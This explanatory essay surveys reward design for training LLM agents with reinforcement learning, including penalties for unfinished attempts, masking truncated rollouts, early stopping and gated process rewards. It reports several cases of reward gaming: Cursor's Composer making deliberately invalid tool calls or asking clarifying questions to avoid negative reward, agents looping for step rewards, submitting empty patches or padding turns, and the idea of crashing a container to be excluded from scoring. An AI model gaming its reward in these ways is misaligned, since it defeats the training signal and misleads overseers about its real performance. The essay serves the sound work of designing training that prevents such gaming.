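
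Each of the checklist's four parts receives a score of 2p − 1, where p is the weighted share of its items that the agent passed. The overall score is a weighted average of the parts and runs from −1 to 1. For harmful requests, the weights are 3.0 for the choice of tools, 2.5 for the response, 0.5 for inputs and zero for helpfulness. For ordinary requests, helpfulness has a weight of 3.0 and the other three have 0.5 each. The full reward is

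R = checklist score + reasoning penalty, if the attempt reaches its stop condition

R = −0.5, if it does not

The reasoning penalty is the −0.6 for a final response without reasoning. Each attempt was limited to four turns of up to 1,024 tokens each. An agent that reasons at length can use up that allowance quickly, so the −0.5 also favours shorter reasoning.

Loye and colleagues trained three models, with eight attempts per task. The table compares each model before and after training with the checklist reward. The risk score is the average score on four safety benchmarks, and the tool-honesty score comes from a benchmark that measures hallucinations in tool use.

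| Model | Risk (lower is safer) | Function-calling accuracy | Tool honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7 → 15.9 | 83.7 → 79.5 | 33.6 → 61.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.8 → 24.8 | 85.3 → 82.5 | 42.1 → 58.6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1 → 28.2 | 68.4 → 71.0 | 8.3 → 18.5 |

On Qwen3-8B, the risk score was 8.3 points lower than with the simpler reward adapted from Sha and colleagues, but on Qwen3-14B it was only 1.6 points lower. These results don't show how much the gate contributed, because no run removes it or changes the −0.5. The ablations, which retrain the model with one component changed, compare two ways of setting the weights and remove one part of the checklist at a time.

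A finished attempt can score as low as −1 − 0.6 = −1.6, far below the −0.5 for an unfinished one. To score higher than an unfinished attempt, a finished one must pass more than 25% of the weighted checklist if it includes reasoning, or more than 55% if it doesn't.

For harmful requests, this order is partly defensible, since carrying out the request is worse than running out of tokens. It also leaves the agent a reason to recover from a mistake, because a late refusal still scores higher than either of those outcomes. Suppose the agent has already made a forbidden tool call and failed every item on tools and inputs. It scores −1 if it goes on to complete the harmful task and −0.5 if it hits the token limit. If it stops and refuses in its final response, passing every item there, it scores (−3.0 − 0.5 + 2.5) / 6, or about −0.17.

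The same −0.5 is harder to defend for ordinary requests. A poor but harmless answer that passes 20% of the checklist scores −0.6, so an attempt that rambles until the limit gets a higher reward. A designer could avoid this by setting a lower u for ordinary requests than for harmful ones. Each group contains attempts at a single task, so no group would mix the two values.

It is uncertain how often the problem arose. When Loye and colleagues tested whether repeated checklists gave consistent scores, attempts at harmful requests averaged about −0.30, compared with +0.52 for ordinary requests. The −0.30 average is only slightly above −0.5, and scores vary from task to task. On any task where the finished attempts averaged less than −0.5, training would have reinforced the unfinished ones.

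### When not finishing is the safer bet

The baseline that replaces the checklist with a safety model (+1 for finishing safely, −1 for finishing unsafely, −0.5 for not finishing) makes the trade-off easier to calculate. If the agent expects an unsafe verdict with probability p, finishing earns on average

(1 − p)·1 + p·(−1) = 1 − 2p

If an agent's probability p of being judged unsafe is above 0.75, its expected reward for finishing is lower than the −0.5 it gets for an unfinished attempt, so it does better by never finishing.

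The same threshold applies within a group. If one of eight attempts finishes safely, five finish unsafely and two run out of tokens, the average reward is −0.625, and the advantages are +2.50 for the safe attempt, −0.58 for each unsafe one and +0.19 for each unfinished one. Training reinforces the safe attempt most, but it also reinforces running out of tokens. If two attempts had finished safely and four unsafely, the average would have been −0.375 and the unfinished attempts would have had a negative advantage.

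For any u between −1 and 0, not finishing earns a higher expected reward than finishing when the probability of an unsafe verdict exceeds p = (1 − u) / 2. This threshold is 50% at u = 0 and 95% at u = −0.9. At u = −1, not finishing never earns more, but an agent that cannot yet behave safely then loses nothing by finishing unsafely. Whether finishing unsafely is worse than not finishing depends on the deployment. An unsafe action may do real harm, while an unfinished attempt may only waste the user's time.

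This order of rewards may have contributed to the collapse of GLM-4.7-Flash under this baseline. Loye and colleagues count a model as collapsed when its function-calling accuracy is below 0.5% and most of its outputs repeat text or contain no tool calls. A model rewarded for not finishing would be expected to repeat text until it reached the limit. But the order of the rewards cannot be the whole explanation, because the model also collapsed under the reward adapted from Sha and colleagues, which gives zero to both unfinished attempts and the worst finished ones.

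### A tie with the worst answers

In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) also gave unfinished attempts −0.5, but set this equal to the lowest score for a finished answer. They trained a four-billion-parameter model to find suitable tools in a large library and call them, with a limit of 15 turns. A judge model checks whether the final answer is complete, whether it is faithful to the tool results, and whether those results were sufficient. An answer that passes all three checks earns 1.5. An attempt counts as unfinished if it gives no answer, including when the agent runs out of turns.

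The agent can earn up to 0.1 for finding the tools used in a reference solution and up to 0.4 for calling them successfully. These rewards are added to the answer score, which is −0.5 for an unfinished attempt, so an unfinished attempt can receive at most 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0. The penalty therefore acts as a gate on this part of the reward without multiplying anything by C.

An unfinished attempt can still outscore a finished one that is more useful to the user. An agent that calls every reference tool successfully but never answers gets 0. If those tools fail and the agent honestly reports this, the judge gives −0.5 for an answer without sufficient evidence. Failed calls earn no credit, so the total is at most −0.4.

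Ties can also let a minor reward determine whether the agent learns to finish. Yue and colleagues give a separate reward for correct formatting and planning on each turn, whether or not the agent finishes. The final answer turn can earn only half the usual credit because it contains no plan. On this reward, a flawless four-turn attempt with an answer scores 0.875, while a flawless 15-turn attempt without one scores 1.

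Suppose five attempts finish in four turns with the worst kind of answer, three never answer, and all eight earn the same credit for tools. Their main rewards are equal, and so are their rewards for good plans, which are zero whenever the answer score is negative. Only the formatting reward differs. The training method divides each of the three rewards by its own standard deviation before combining them, so the small difference in formatting becomes an advantage of +1.29 for the unfinished attempts and −0.77 for the finished ones. The formatting reward's weight of 0.25 reduces these to +0.32 and −0.19, but the other two rewards do not offset them.

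The formatting reward was still useful overall, since success on one benchmark fell from 49.7% to 44.2% when Yue and colleagues removed it. A better fix than removing it would be to break the tie by giving a missing answer slightly less than −0.5. Even −0.51 would be enough in this group, because the main reward has a weight of 1. The combined advantage would then be about −0.97 for the unfinished attempts and +0.58 for the finished ones.

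## Scoring unfinished attempts or leaving them out of training

Masking leaves an unfinished attempt out of the update, which avoids the choice of u. The effect on the rest of the group depends on when the training system drops the attempt. It can drop the attempt before computing the group's average reward, or it can count the attempt as a failure in that average and then set the attempt's advantage to zero.

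Suppose an agent makes four attempts to fix a bug, and each earns 1 if the agent submits a patch that passes the tests and 0 otherwise. The agent submits a working patch in one attempt and failing patches in two. In the fourth, it runs out of turns before submitting, with a working fix in the repository.

| Attempt | Gate, u = 0 | Masked before averaging | Masked after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
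| Submitted, tests pass | +1.73 | +1.41 | +1.73 |
| Out of turns, repair would pass | −0.58 | no update | no update |
| Submitted, tests fail (two attempts) | −0.58 each | −0.71 each | −0.58 each |

The gate directly discourages every step that led to the unsubmitted repair, which both forms of masking avoid. With masking before averaging, the advantages of the three finished attempts add up to zero, so overall they do not favour finishing. With masking after averaging, they add up to about +0.58 because the unfinished attempt lowered the average. This weakly and indirectly encourages finishing, an effect the gate also has.

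### Why developers mask

The usual argument for masking is that a truncated attempt may have been sound. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues this for mathematics problems, where a penalty for hitting the limit can punish good reasoning just for its length and give the model a misleading signal about whether that reasoning was valid. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same idea to a multi-turn agent that examines images with tools. It masks attempts that exceed the length or round limit, partly because they made training unstable and partly because penalizing them would discourage long exploration.

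How strong this argument is depends on the budget in deployment. If users will run the agent with the same budget as in training, an attempt that exhausts it would fail for them too, so a low score is accurate. If the training budget is smaller to save computing time, some truncated attempts would have succeeded in real use, and their low scores are noise.

Masking is easiest to defend when the agent did not cause the failure. *SWE-Master* (2026), which trains a coding agent with a limit of 150 turns, masks an attempt if the agent's container (the isolated environment it runs in) fails or a server returns an error. However, an agent able to crash its own container could use this exemption to avoid a low score.

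### Escaping a bad score

Leaving an attempt out of training, or masking it, has the same direct effect on the update as giving it exactly the average score. So on a task where a real attempt would probably score below average, the agent does better if the training system masks its attempt.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how this happened at Cursor, which makes a code editor. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly on real use. The company collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests the new version before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours.

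Cursor's training system originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never receive a negative reward. Cursor fixed the problem by including the invalid calls in training as negative examples.

Training could encourage broken calls even when they are left out of it, probably by making real attempts less likely. Suppose real attempts at a hard request score −1 four times out of five and +1 otherwise, for an average of −0.6. If the baseline is zero, training tends to make real attempts at such requests less likely. The probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to one, so broken calls gain some of the probability that real attempts lose. On easy requests, where real attempts average above zero, the same process makes broken calls rarer. Scoring a broken call at −1 prevents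 the problem, because it then scores below the average real attempt even on the hard request.

Discarding a malformed tool call is safer if the attempt continues and receives a score. In *ClawGym II* (2026), the software around the agent asks for a new response after a malformed call. The training system then discards the malformed call but keeps the continued attempt with its final reward. The agent cannot avoid a bad result by making a malformed call, though it receives no direct penalty for one.

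Composer's other way of avoiding bad scores, which did not involve discarded data, was to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. It learned to do this because part of its reward came from its edits to users' code, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a change, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Jackson and colleagues noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the rate.

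A completion gate that checks for a proper stop would not have caught these questions, because a reply that ends in a question has ended normally. Cursor's account shows that both escapes can arise in a deployed product, but not how common they are, because Cursor gives no count of the broken calls. It also does not describe the new edit reward.

In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the blogger kalomaze makes a general case against masking overlong answers. Nobody filters these answers out after deployment, so masking them in training optimizes the model for different outcomes from the ones users get. Masking "is the absence of pressure", in kalomaze's words, and a model doesn't learn to avoid situations that training ignores. Masking also removes more attempts at harder problems, which tend to need longer reasoning.

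kalomaze also objects that masking after averaging is inconsistent, because the truncated answer lowers the average as a failure but is then left out of training. That is true, but this inconsistency also produces the weak push towards finishing shown in the table, so "absence of pressure" is slightly too strong for this form of masking. kalomaze grants that adding a length penalty might teach the model to stay within the limit, after which the mask would rarely apply, but many public implementations leave the penalty out.

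### Evidence from single answers

Most of the controlled evidence comes from models that write one long answer to a mathematics or coding problem in a single turn, without tools. *DAPO* trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, sampling 16 answers to each and giving +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Leaving truncated answers out of the training loss raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30 to 36.

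*DAPO* also introduced a graduated length penalty. For an answer of n tokens, the training system adds the following to the reward:

R_length = 0, if n is at most 16,384

R_length = (16,384 − n) / 4,096, if n is between 16,384 and 20,480

R_length = −1, if n is over 20,480

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 after the length penalty. The penalty starts before the cutoff, so it pushes the model to shorten answers that are still complete. A correct answer within the limit earns at least 0 and a wrong one at most −1, so a short wrong answer cannot outscore a long correct one. Adding this penalty raised the AIME score from 38 to 41.

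The published results list the penalty as an addition to the filter. However, kalomaze quotes the documentation of verl, a widely used training library, according to which most of the *DAPO* experiments, including the best one, ran without the filter because the two techniques overlapped. If so, part of the final recipe's success came from scoring long answers rather than ignoring them.

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) tested the filter separately on two versions of an eight-billion-parameter model, with limits of about 8,000, 16,000 and 20,000 tokens. The filter helped substantially at 8,000 tokens. At 20,000, most of the benefit disappeared, and models trained with the filter wrote longer answers than models trained without it. Many of the answers that exceeded the higher limit were repetitive or failed to stop, including some that had already reached the correct result.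 The simplified recipe the paper recommends leaves the filter out.

One of Liu and colleagues' findings supports masking. When they trained the instruction-tuned version without the filter, a growing share of its overlong answers consisted of endless repetition. With the filter, that share fell, which they take as a sign that the model had learned to distinguish ending an answer from being cut off. But because this is a share of overlong answers only, it would also fall if the filter led to more overlong answers that were not repetitive.

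*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found a similar pattern while training in stages with increasing token limits. Filtering out truncated answers helped in the first stage, at 8,000 tokens, where penalizing them added a lot of noise. In the last stage, at 32,000 tokens, the model trained without filtering wrote shorter answers and still performed better, particularly on coding benchmarks. The earlier Skywork-OR1 project found no clear benefit from filtering even at 8,000 tokens, so it does not always help at short limits.

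This is probably because a tight limit cuts off many answers that were on course to be correct, while a generous one mostly cuts off answers that would never have ended. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) applies this distinction to coding models by masking a truncated answer only if it is not incorrect and does not repeat itself, and scoring the rest. Training was more stable and final performance was better than with masking every truncated answer or none. When all of them were masked, performance rose quickly at first and then declined. More masking also made answers grow faster towards the limit, as one would expect from kalomaze's argument.

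kalomaze's own example is less conclusive. Open-R1, a Hugging Face project, called the filter essential to stability, but its developers later found that test results fell while training rewards rose. They traced the problem to small batches. kalomaze doubts this, because one of the runs with the largest batch also seemed to be deteriorating, but admits that too many other factors varied to prove that masking was the cause.

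### Evidence from multi-turn agents

For agents, the choice is harder to settle from published results. DeepSWE, a 32-billion-parameter coding agent, was trained with masking. rLLM's *deep swe*, the documentation for the agent's training software, lists attempts that exceed the length limit or time out among those masked. Together AI reports that 200 steps of reinforcement learning raised the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 23% to 42%. NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)*, a training recipe for coding agents with up to 200 turns, also turns on the overlong filter. These projects show that training can succeed with masking, but they don't show whether masking contributed to the success.

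*SWE-Master* provides the most direct comparison. Its developers first trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate successful bug fixes, then used reinforcement learning with four attempts per bug. When they masked truncated attempts, as DeepSWE had done, the reward declined steadily until training collapsed.

Their replacement submits the agent's current work when its time, tokens or turns run out. If that work passes the tests, the attempt earns 0.5, half the usual reward. In the four-attempt example, the unsubmitted repair would get an advantage of about +0.30, compared with +1.51 for the submitted one. Training was stable with this reward, and the success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 57.8% to 61.4%.

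This comparison changes two things at once, because the replacement scores truncated attempts instead of ignoring them and also gives positive reward to those that pass, which a completion gate would not allow. Training with a gate at u = 0 might also have collapsed, because there would have been too few successful attempts to learn from. *SWE-Master* attributes the two agents' different outcomes to their starting points and data, because DeepSWE began without imitation training and practised on simpler tasks.

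Half credit also did little to make the agent finish early. After reinforcement learning, its attempts at test time most often lasted 120 to 140 of the 150 allowed turns, longer than before, even though during training it had seen a count of the remaining turns after each one. Much of the extra work was running tests and changing code, so the added turns were not necessarily wasted. A developer who wants an agent to submit sooner would need a stronger incentive.

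### When the training system cuts attempts short

Some training systems stop attempts that look unlikely to be useful, to save computing time. The completion indicator is then 0 because of the system's prediction, and a fixed penalty may punish the agent for the system's mistake.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) accept that risk in *ESPO*. Their method trains a model on mathematics problems and uses a second model, the critic, to estimate the reward still to come. At each token, the system measures how much less likely the chosen token was than the model's most likely token. It keeps a running average of this gap and stops the answer when the average is high relative to the critic's estimate. The last token then receives a failure reward, r_fail.

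If the critic's estimate at the cut was V, the error there is r_fail − V. The algorithm passes this error back to earlier tokens, shrinking it by a constant factor at each step. Tokens close to the cut are therefore penalized most, unlike in the group-relative method, where every token in an attempt has the same advantage.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rule sometimes cuts off answers that would have recovered, which biases training. To limit this, they cut off no answers until the critic's estimates have settled. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 73.2% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 71.2% for the same algorithm without cutoffs, and generated 22% fewer tokens. A version that cut off answers at random scored 42.4% on AIME, below the 45.3% for training without cutoffs and the 46.3% for the full method. Treating cut-off answers as failures therefore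 seems to work only when most of them would have failed anyway.

The training system can also predict an attempt's outcome and base the reward on that prediction. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) does this in simulated retail customer service, a multi-turn task, using a predictor called Precog-RM. Precog-RM compares an attempt's actions and their results so far with those of earlier successes and failures on the same task. When it is confident enough, the system ends the attempt and gives it the reward for the predicted outcome. The table shows the results for an eight-billion-parameter model, which passed 20.8% of the test tasks before training.

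| Training setting | Computation saved | Test tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 0% | 35.0% ± 3.6 |
| 80% confidence, a quarter of each group always runs to the end | 10.1% | 35.6% ± 2.1 |
| 80% confidence, any attempt can stop, example attempts collected in advance | 47.3% | 31.9% ± 3.7 |
| 70% confidence, otherwise the same | 63.0% | 28.3% ± 3.4 |

With only three runs per setting, the first three results are hard to tell apart, but the last one showed only about half of the gain from training. In a separate test on the same benchmark, 74% of the predictions made at 80% confidence were correct, so roughly a quarter of the stopped attempts would have received the wrong reward.

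This method also conflicts with a completion gate. An attempt that looks successful at turn 8 earns full reward without reaching the end, so the agent gets no practice at the closing steps, such as confirming a refund. Requiring some attempts in each group to run to completion, as in the second row, keeps some of that practice. A stricter version could stop only predicted failures, so every positive reward would come from a finished attempt.

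*Selective Rollout* (Zhai and Wang, 2026) drops whole groups of attempts instead of single attempts. Zhai and Wang trained a multi-turn agent on household tasks in a text-based simulator, with eight attempts per task and up to 30 actions in each. After ten actions, the system measures how much the eight action sequences differ. If they are nearly identical, it stops all eight attempts and leaves the group out of training, on the theory that they will all end with the same reward and teach the model nothing.

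In a test on 100 groups, the rule would have stopped 21, and 17 of those did end with equal rewards. The other four contained both successes and failures, and their attempts had all begun with the same drawer-by-drawer search. Over four training runs, the method cut training time by 10.7%. Success on 50 unseen tasks rose by 2.5 percentage points, or little more than one task.

The system stops a group only when all eight attempts look alike, so a single attempt cannot avoid a bad score by repeating itself. But the theory relies on a pass-or-fail reward. With progress rewards or a penalty for not finishing, attempts that begin identically could still end with different rewards, and stopping the group would discard the information in those differences.

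*DUET* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the bias that comes from dropping individual attempts. It trains models to write single answers to mathematics problems. The system checks each attempt for a final answer in a recognizable format and sets a length threshold that about 80% of recent attempts stayed within. When attempts pass this threshold without a final answer, the system stops most of them and leaves them out of the update, but it lets a random 5% continue to their natural end and counts each of those 20 times.

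Simply dropping slow attempts would bias training towards problems that the model can already solve, because slow attempts are more common on hard problems. Suppose 200 attempts at hard problems pass the threshold, and 75% of them would eventually succeed and earn a reward of 1. With a fixed baseline of 0.35, their average advantage would be 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.40, so together they should push the model towards this kind of slow reasoning with a total weight of 200 × 0.40 = 80. If the system drops them all, that weight is zero, while fast attempts keep their full weight.

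With the random 5%, about ten of the 200 slow attempts continue. Because they were chosen by chance, their average advantage is still expected to be 0.40. Each counts 20 times, so the expected total is 10 × 20 × 0.40 = 80, the same as without stopping. If only 5% of the slow attempts would have succeeded, the total without stopping would be 200 × (0.05 − 0.35) = −60, and counting ten attempts 20 times each gives the same expected total. Training therefore still discourages slow attempts that rarely succeed, whereas masking would have removed that penalty.

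In general, let Z be an attempt's contribution to the update and ε the probability that it continues. Its expected contribution is

ε · (Z / ε) + (1 − ε) · 0 = Z

This holds only if the baseline does not depend on the attempt, but the group average does, so the correction is approximate with the group-relative advantages that Hu and colleagues use in practice. The method also makes individual updates noisier. If all eight attempts in a group pass the threshold, there is a 66% chance that none continues, and any that does continue has 20 times its normal influence.

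In a test with half the usual number of attempts, adding only the stopping rule raised a small model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 56.4% to 61.3% and made training almost twice as fast. In the full system, which also gives more attempts to the most informative problems, the score stayed between 61.4% and 62.1% as the share of slow attempts allowed to continue varied from 1% to 20%. None of these settings drops every slow attempt, so the effect of the correction cannot be measured from them.

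## Combining the gate with rewards for progress and good conduct

The quality score Q can combine the outcome with rewards for progress and for good conduct, such as basing an answer on retrieved evidence. If these extra rewards are large or easy to collect, an agent may pursue them and neglect the task, even with a gate.

Let O be the outcome reward and P the total of all the other rewards. The simplest combination is a sum:

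R = O + P

Alternatively, the designer can multiply P by a gate g, which is 0 for a bad outcome and higher for a good one:

R = O + g·P

A designer can also rank the rewards, so that the agent earns a lower-priority reward only if a higher-priority one passes a threshold. With two ranks, this is the same as multiplying the lower-priority reward by a yes-or-no gate. Extra ranks allow finer rules, such as giving no credit for choosing a useful tool if the call is malformed. With either kind of gate, the agent always receives O, so u is the value of O for an unfinished attempt.

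### Gated Reward Accumulation

Sun and colleagues ranked the rewards for their bug-fixing agent and called the method Gated Reward Accumulation. The outcome reward has the highest priority, and its values include −2 for never submitting, −1 for submitting an empty patch and 0 for a failing patch. The reward for a correctly formatted action comes next, followed by the rewards for running a tool without error and for the choice of tool. A malformed action therefore earns no tool rewards, and an attempt that never submits or submits an empty patch earns no step rewards. This is stricter than only checking for a call to Submit, because an empty patch would pass that check.

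The model first learned to imitate about 3,000 attempts by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. It then trained with reinforcement learning for up to 100 steps on the same 457 bugs. The table shows its results on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three random seeds.

| Training | Submitted | Submitted with a change | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 47.6% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
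| Rewards added, step 25 | 19.4% | 6.6% | 0% |
| Rewards added, step 100 | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Gated, step 25 | 67.0% | 23.8% | 0.2% |
| Gated, step 75 | 93.8% | 22.4% | 0.2% |
| Gated, step 100 | 80.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |

When the rewards were added without the gate, the total reward rose throughout training while the outcome reward fell. A developer watching only the total would have thought the run was succeeding. With the gate, the outcome reward and the step rewards rose together.

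The gate taught the agent to submit, but most of the extra submissions were empty. At step 75, the agent submitted in 93.8% of attempts but had changed the repository in only 22.4%, so about 71% of all attempts ended with an empty patch, up from 28% before reinforcement learning. By step 100, the agent changed the repository less often than it had at the start. The paper's abstract reports the peak submission rate alongside a modification rate of 23.8%, but the agent reached the two at different points in training.

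The share of bugs solved stayed at 0.2%, or one bug in 500. On a second test of 50 Linux kernel crashes, submissions rose from 22% to 86% at step 75 and submissions with a change rose from 12% to 42%, but the agent solved none of the crashes. Submission rates are a poor guide to ability. In the same setup, DeepSeek-R1 submitted in only 18.8% of its attempts on SWE-bench Verified, yet it solved 5.4% of the bugs.

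The outcome scale helps explain the empty patches. In a group of eight attempts, suppose that four never submit, three submit empty patches, and one submits a failing patch on turn 5 and keeps 2 in step rewards. The average reward is −1.125. The failing patch gets an advantage of +2.46, each empty patch gets +0.10, and each unsubmitted attempt gets −0.69. Training mostly reinforces the real attempt, but it slightly reinforces the empty patches too. If no attempt in the group changes the repository, the empty patches get all the positive advantage. Scoring an empty patch at −2 would remove this effect, but the agent might then take longer to discover that submitting is worthwhile.

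### Four thresholds and an ambiguity

Sun and colleagues also varied the threshold that the outcome reward has to pass. When the outcome reward equals the threshold, the gate is closed according to their equation but open according to their prose. Every threshold they tested is a possible value of the outcome reward, so this discrepancy affects every setting.

| Threshold | Agent keeps step rewards, by the prose | Agent keeps step rewards, by the equation | Reported result |
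|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Always | If it submits anything | Submissions and changes fell to zero after 75 steps |
| −1 | If it submits anything | If it submits a real patch | Faster improvement than at 10 |
| 0 | If it submits a real patch | If the patch passes | The main results above |
| 10 | If the patch passes | Never | Slower improvement than at −1 |

The collapse at a threshold of −2 fits the prose description, under which that threshold never closes the gate and the rewards are effectively added together. Under the equation, the same threshold would have withheld step rewards from every attempt that never submitted. That should have stopped the agent from collecting them by looping.

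The prose isn't consistent either. A malformed action gets a format reward of 0, which equals the threshold, and here the tie is described as closing the gate. No single rule for ties fits both descriptions. A designer can avoid ties by setting each threshold between two possible scores, such as at −0.5 for the outcome reward and 0.05 for the format reward.

The slower improvement at a threshold of 10 suggests that step rewards sped up learning to submit, but the agent could still learn to submit with almost none of them. At that threshold, only a solved bug could open the gate, and the agent solved almost no bugs, so it must have learned to submit almost entirely from the outcome scale of −2, −1 and 0.

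### Looping and padding

The table below shows what an agent earns if every turn is a valid shell, editor or Submit call worth 0.4 and these rewards add up over the attempt.

| Attempt | Added | Gate opens for a real patch | Gate opens for a solved bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 searches, no submission | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| Empty patch on turn 5 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Failing patch on turn 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Failing patch on turn 15 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
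| Working patch on turn 5 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Working patch on turn 15 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Sun and colleagues do not say whether they sum the step rewards or average them over turns, but the agent's behaviour suggests that they sum them. With averaging, a looping agent would earn 0.4 − 2 = −1.6 even without a gate, which is less than the 0.4 for submitting a failing patch, so it would have had no reason to learn to loop.

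Either gate cuts the reward for looping from 4 to −2, but an agent can still gain by padding, which means making extra valid calls before it submits. If a real patch is enough to open the gate, as in the prose, an agent with a failing patch earns three times as much by submitting on turn 15 as on turn 5. If the gate opens only when the bug is solved, padding earns nothing with a failing patch but can still add as much as 4 with a working one.

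Padding is risky because an agent that misses its last chance to submit receives a reward of −2. On turn 14, an agent with a failing patch can submit for 5.6 or wait one turn for 6. Waiting raises the expected reward only if the chance of missing the final submission is below 5%. The agent had the information it needed to time its submission, since its prompt included a warning about a penalty for exceeding 15 turns and the environment displayed the current turn number after each action. Sun and colleagues don't report turn counts for the gated agent, so it is unclear whether it learned to pad.

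### Gating good conduct on correctness

A gate can also demand a correct result before the agent earns anything for good conduct. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the book subtitled *What Broke & Why*, describes moving to such a gate after an additive reward failed. The agent was a four-billion-parameter model that answered questions by searching. Its reward had five parts:

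- F1, a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one
- a reward for grounding, meaning that the words of the answer appear in the retrieved passages
- a penalty for the number of searches
- a penalty for repeating similar searches
- a penalty for malformed tool calls

Verma first added these together with fixed weights. At step 500, the agent answered about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. At step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50 and the grounding score was about 88%, but exact answers had fallen to about 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302, with outputs growing until they hit the length limit. With the limit doubled, training collapsed again at step 1,416.

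The account is not entirely clear about how much the agent searched. According to one passage, the agent had learned to search a lot, but the results table shows about one search per question at step 1,000. The table fits the reward better, since the reward penalized every search. An agent that runs one search and copies words from the results can score well on grounding, economy and format without finding the answer.

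Verma replaced the sum with

R = F1 + F1·σ(F1)·(conduct score)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) and the conduct score is the grounding reward minus the three penalties. The multiplier F1·σ(F1) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.17 at an F1 of 0.3, 0.31 at 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. An attempt that never gives an answer has an F1 of 0 and earns nothing, so this is also a completion gate with u = 0.

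Suppose that grounding has a weight of 0.5 and there are no penalties. One answer has an F1 of 0.6 and a grounding score of 0.2, and another has an F1 of 0.3 and perfect grounding. Adding the terms gives the less accurate answer the higher reward, 0.80 against 0.70. With the gate, the more accurate answer gets 0.64 and the other gets 0.39.

The gate also switches off the penalties when the answer is wrong. A wrong answer earns 0 whether it follows one search or ten identical searches, so on questions the agent never answers correctly, the reward doesn't discourage wasteful searching. A designer could gate only the grounding reward and apply the penalties to every attempt, but a wrong answer could then score below zero. Unless u were even lower, training could favour not answering at all.

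Verma gives two reasons for using a smooth multiplier instead of a yes-or-no one. The first is that it keeps the reward differentiable, which matters little here because the training algorithm never differentiates the reward. The second, sounder reason is that a graded multiplier gives some credit for good conduct when an answer is nearly right, so attempts in the same group are more likely to receive different rewards.

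In the book's ablations, an agent trained without the gate did not collapse, but it performed worse and declined. An agent trained on F1 alone, with no rewards or penalties for conduct, collapsed into making excessive tool calls. The conduct score therefore seems to have mattered more for avoiding collapse, and the gate for the quality of what the agent learned. The size of the gate's benefit is unknown because the ablation table lists verdicts instead of scores. Verma warns that the gate fails on tasks so hard that the agent almost never gets a partly correct answer, because the gate then hardly ever opens.

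### Too much searching and too little

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, compared a correctness gate with both of the obvious alternatives, adding the rewards and using the outcome alone. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to act as a judge. It receives a question and two long answers, can search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature for evidence, and then picks the better answer. The reward is

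R = E + sign(E)·λ·T

E is 1 if the judge picks the right answer and 0 otherwise, and sign(E) is 1 only when E is positive. T is 1 if the judge chooses the appropriate tool and 0 if it chooses the wrong one. λ was 0.5. A correct verdict therefore earns 1.5 with the appropriate tool and 1 without it, and a wrong verdict earns 0 however well the judge searched.

With E alone, the judge searched too little. Its responses became shorter, it avoided the tools and guessed, and its accuracy fell. When Hu and colleagues added the tool reward without the gate, the judge searched too much, in training and in later tests. They attribute this to the reward it could still receive after a wrong verdict. The gated version avoided both problems, and doubling λ made no statistically significant difference to accuracy.

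This is useful evidence that a gate can preserve a reward for intermediate steps while limiting its abuse. But the two versions may have differed in more than the gate. The ungated reward ranged from −0.5 to 1.5, which implies that a bad choice of tool could reduce the reward, whereas under the gated formula a bad choice earns nothing.

The gate's test is also unusually easy to pass, because a judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time. If it guesses and makes the appropriate tool call, it earns the extra 0.5 half the time, or 0.25 on average. Without the gate, the same call would earn 0.5 every time, so the gate only halves the reward for pointless searching. On a task where a guess is almost never right, such as fixing a bug, the same gate would remove nearly all of that reward.

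### Designs that keep partial credit

Withholding all positive reward from failed attempts has a cost: the agent learns nothing from how close they came. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, found that 38% of their training tasks had no variation in reward when only completed tasks earned any. They were training a four-billion-parameter customer-service agent to cope with failing tools, such as a lookup that times out or returns out-of-date information. Instead of a gate, they capped the reward for attempts that do not complete the task:

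R = e·r, if the agent completes the task

R = 0.3·m·r, if it does not

Here m is the share of required actions that the agent carried out. The efficiency factor e is 1 for attempts of up to 12 steps, then falls by 0.02 per step until it reaches 0.3. The repetition factor r is 1, 0.5 or 0, and it is 0 if the agent makes the same call four or more times.

The cap keeps partial credit low enough that completing a task quickly is always much better. An agent that completes a task in 12 steps without repetition earns 1, while one that carries out half of the required actions earns at most 0.15. But at 47 steps, e reaches its floor and a completed attempt earns 0.3, the same as an incomplete attempt that includes every required action. An attempt can include every required action and still be incomplete if, for example, the agent also made an extra change that spoiled the result.

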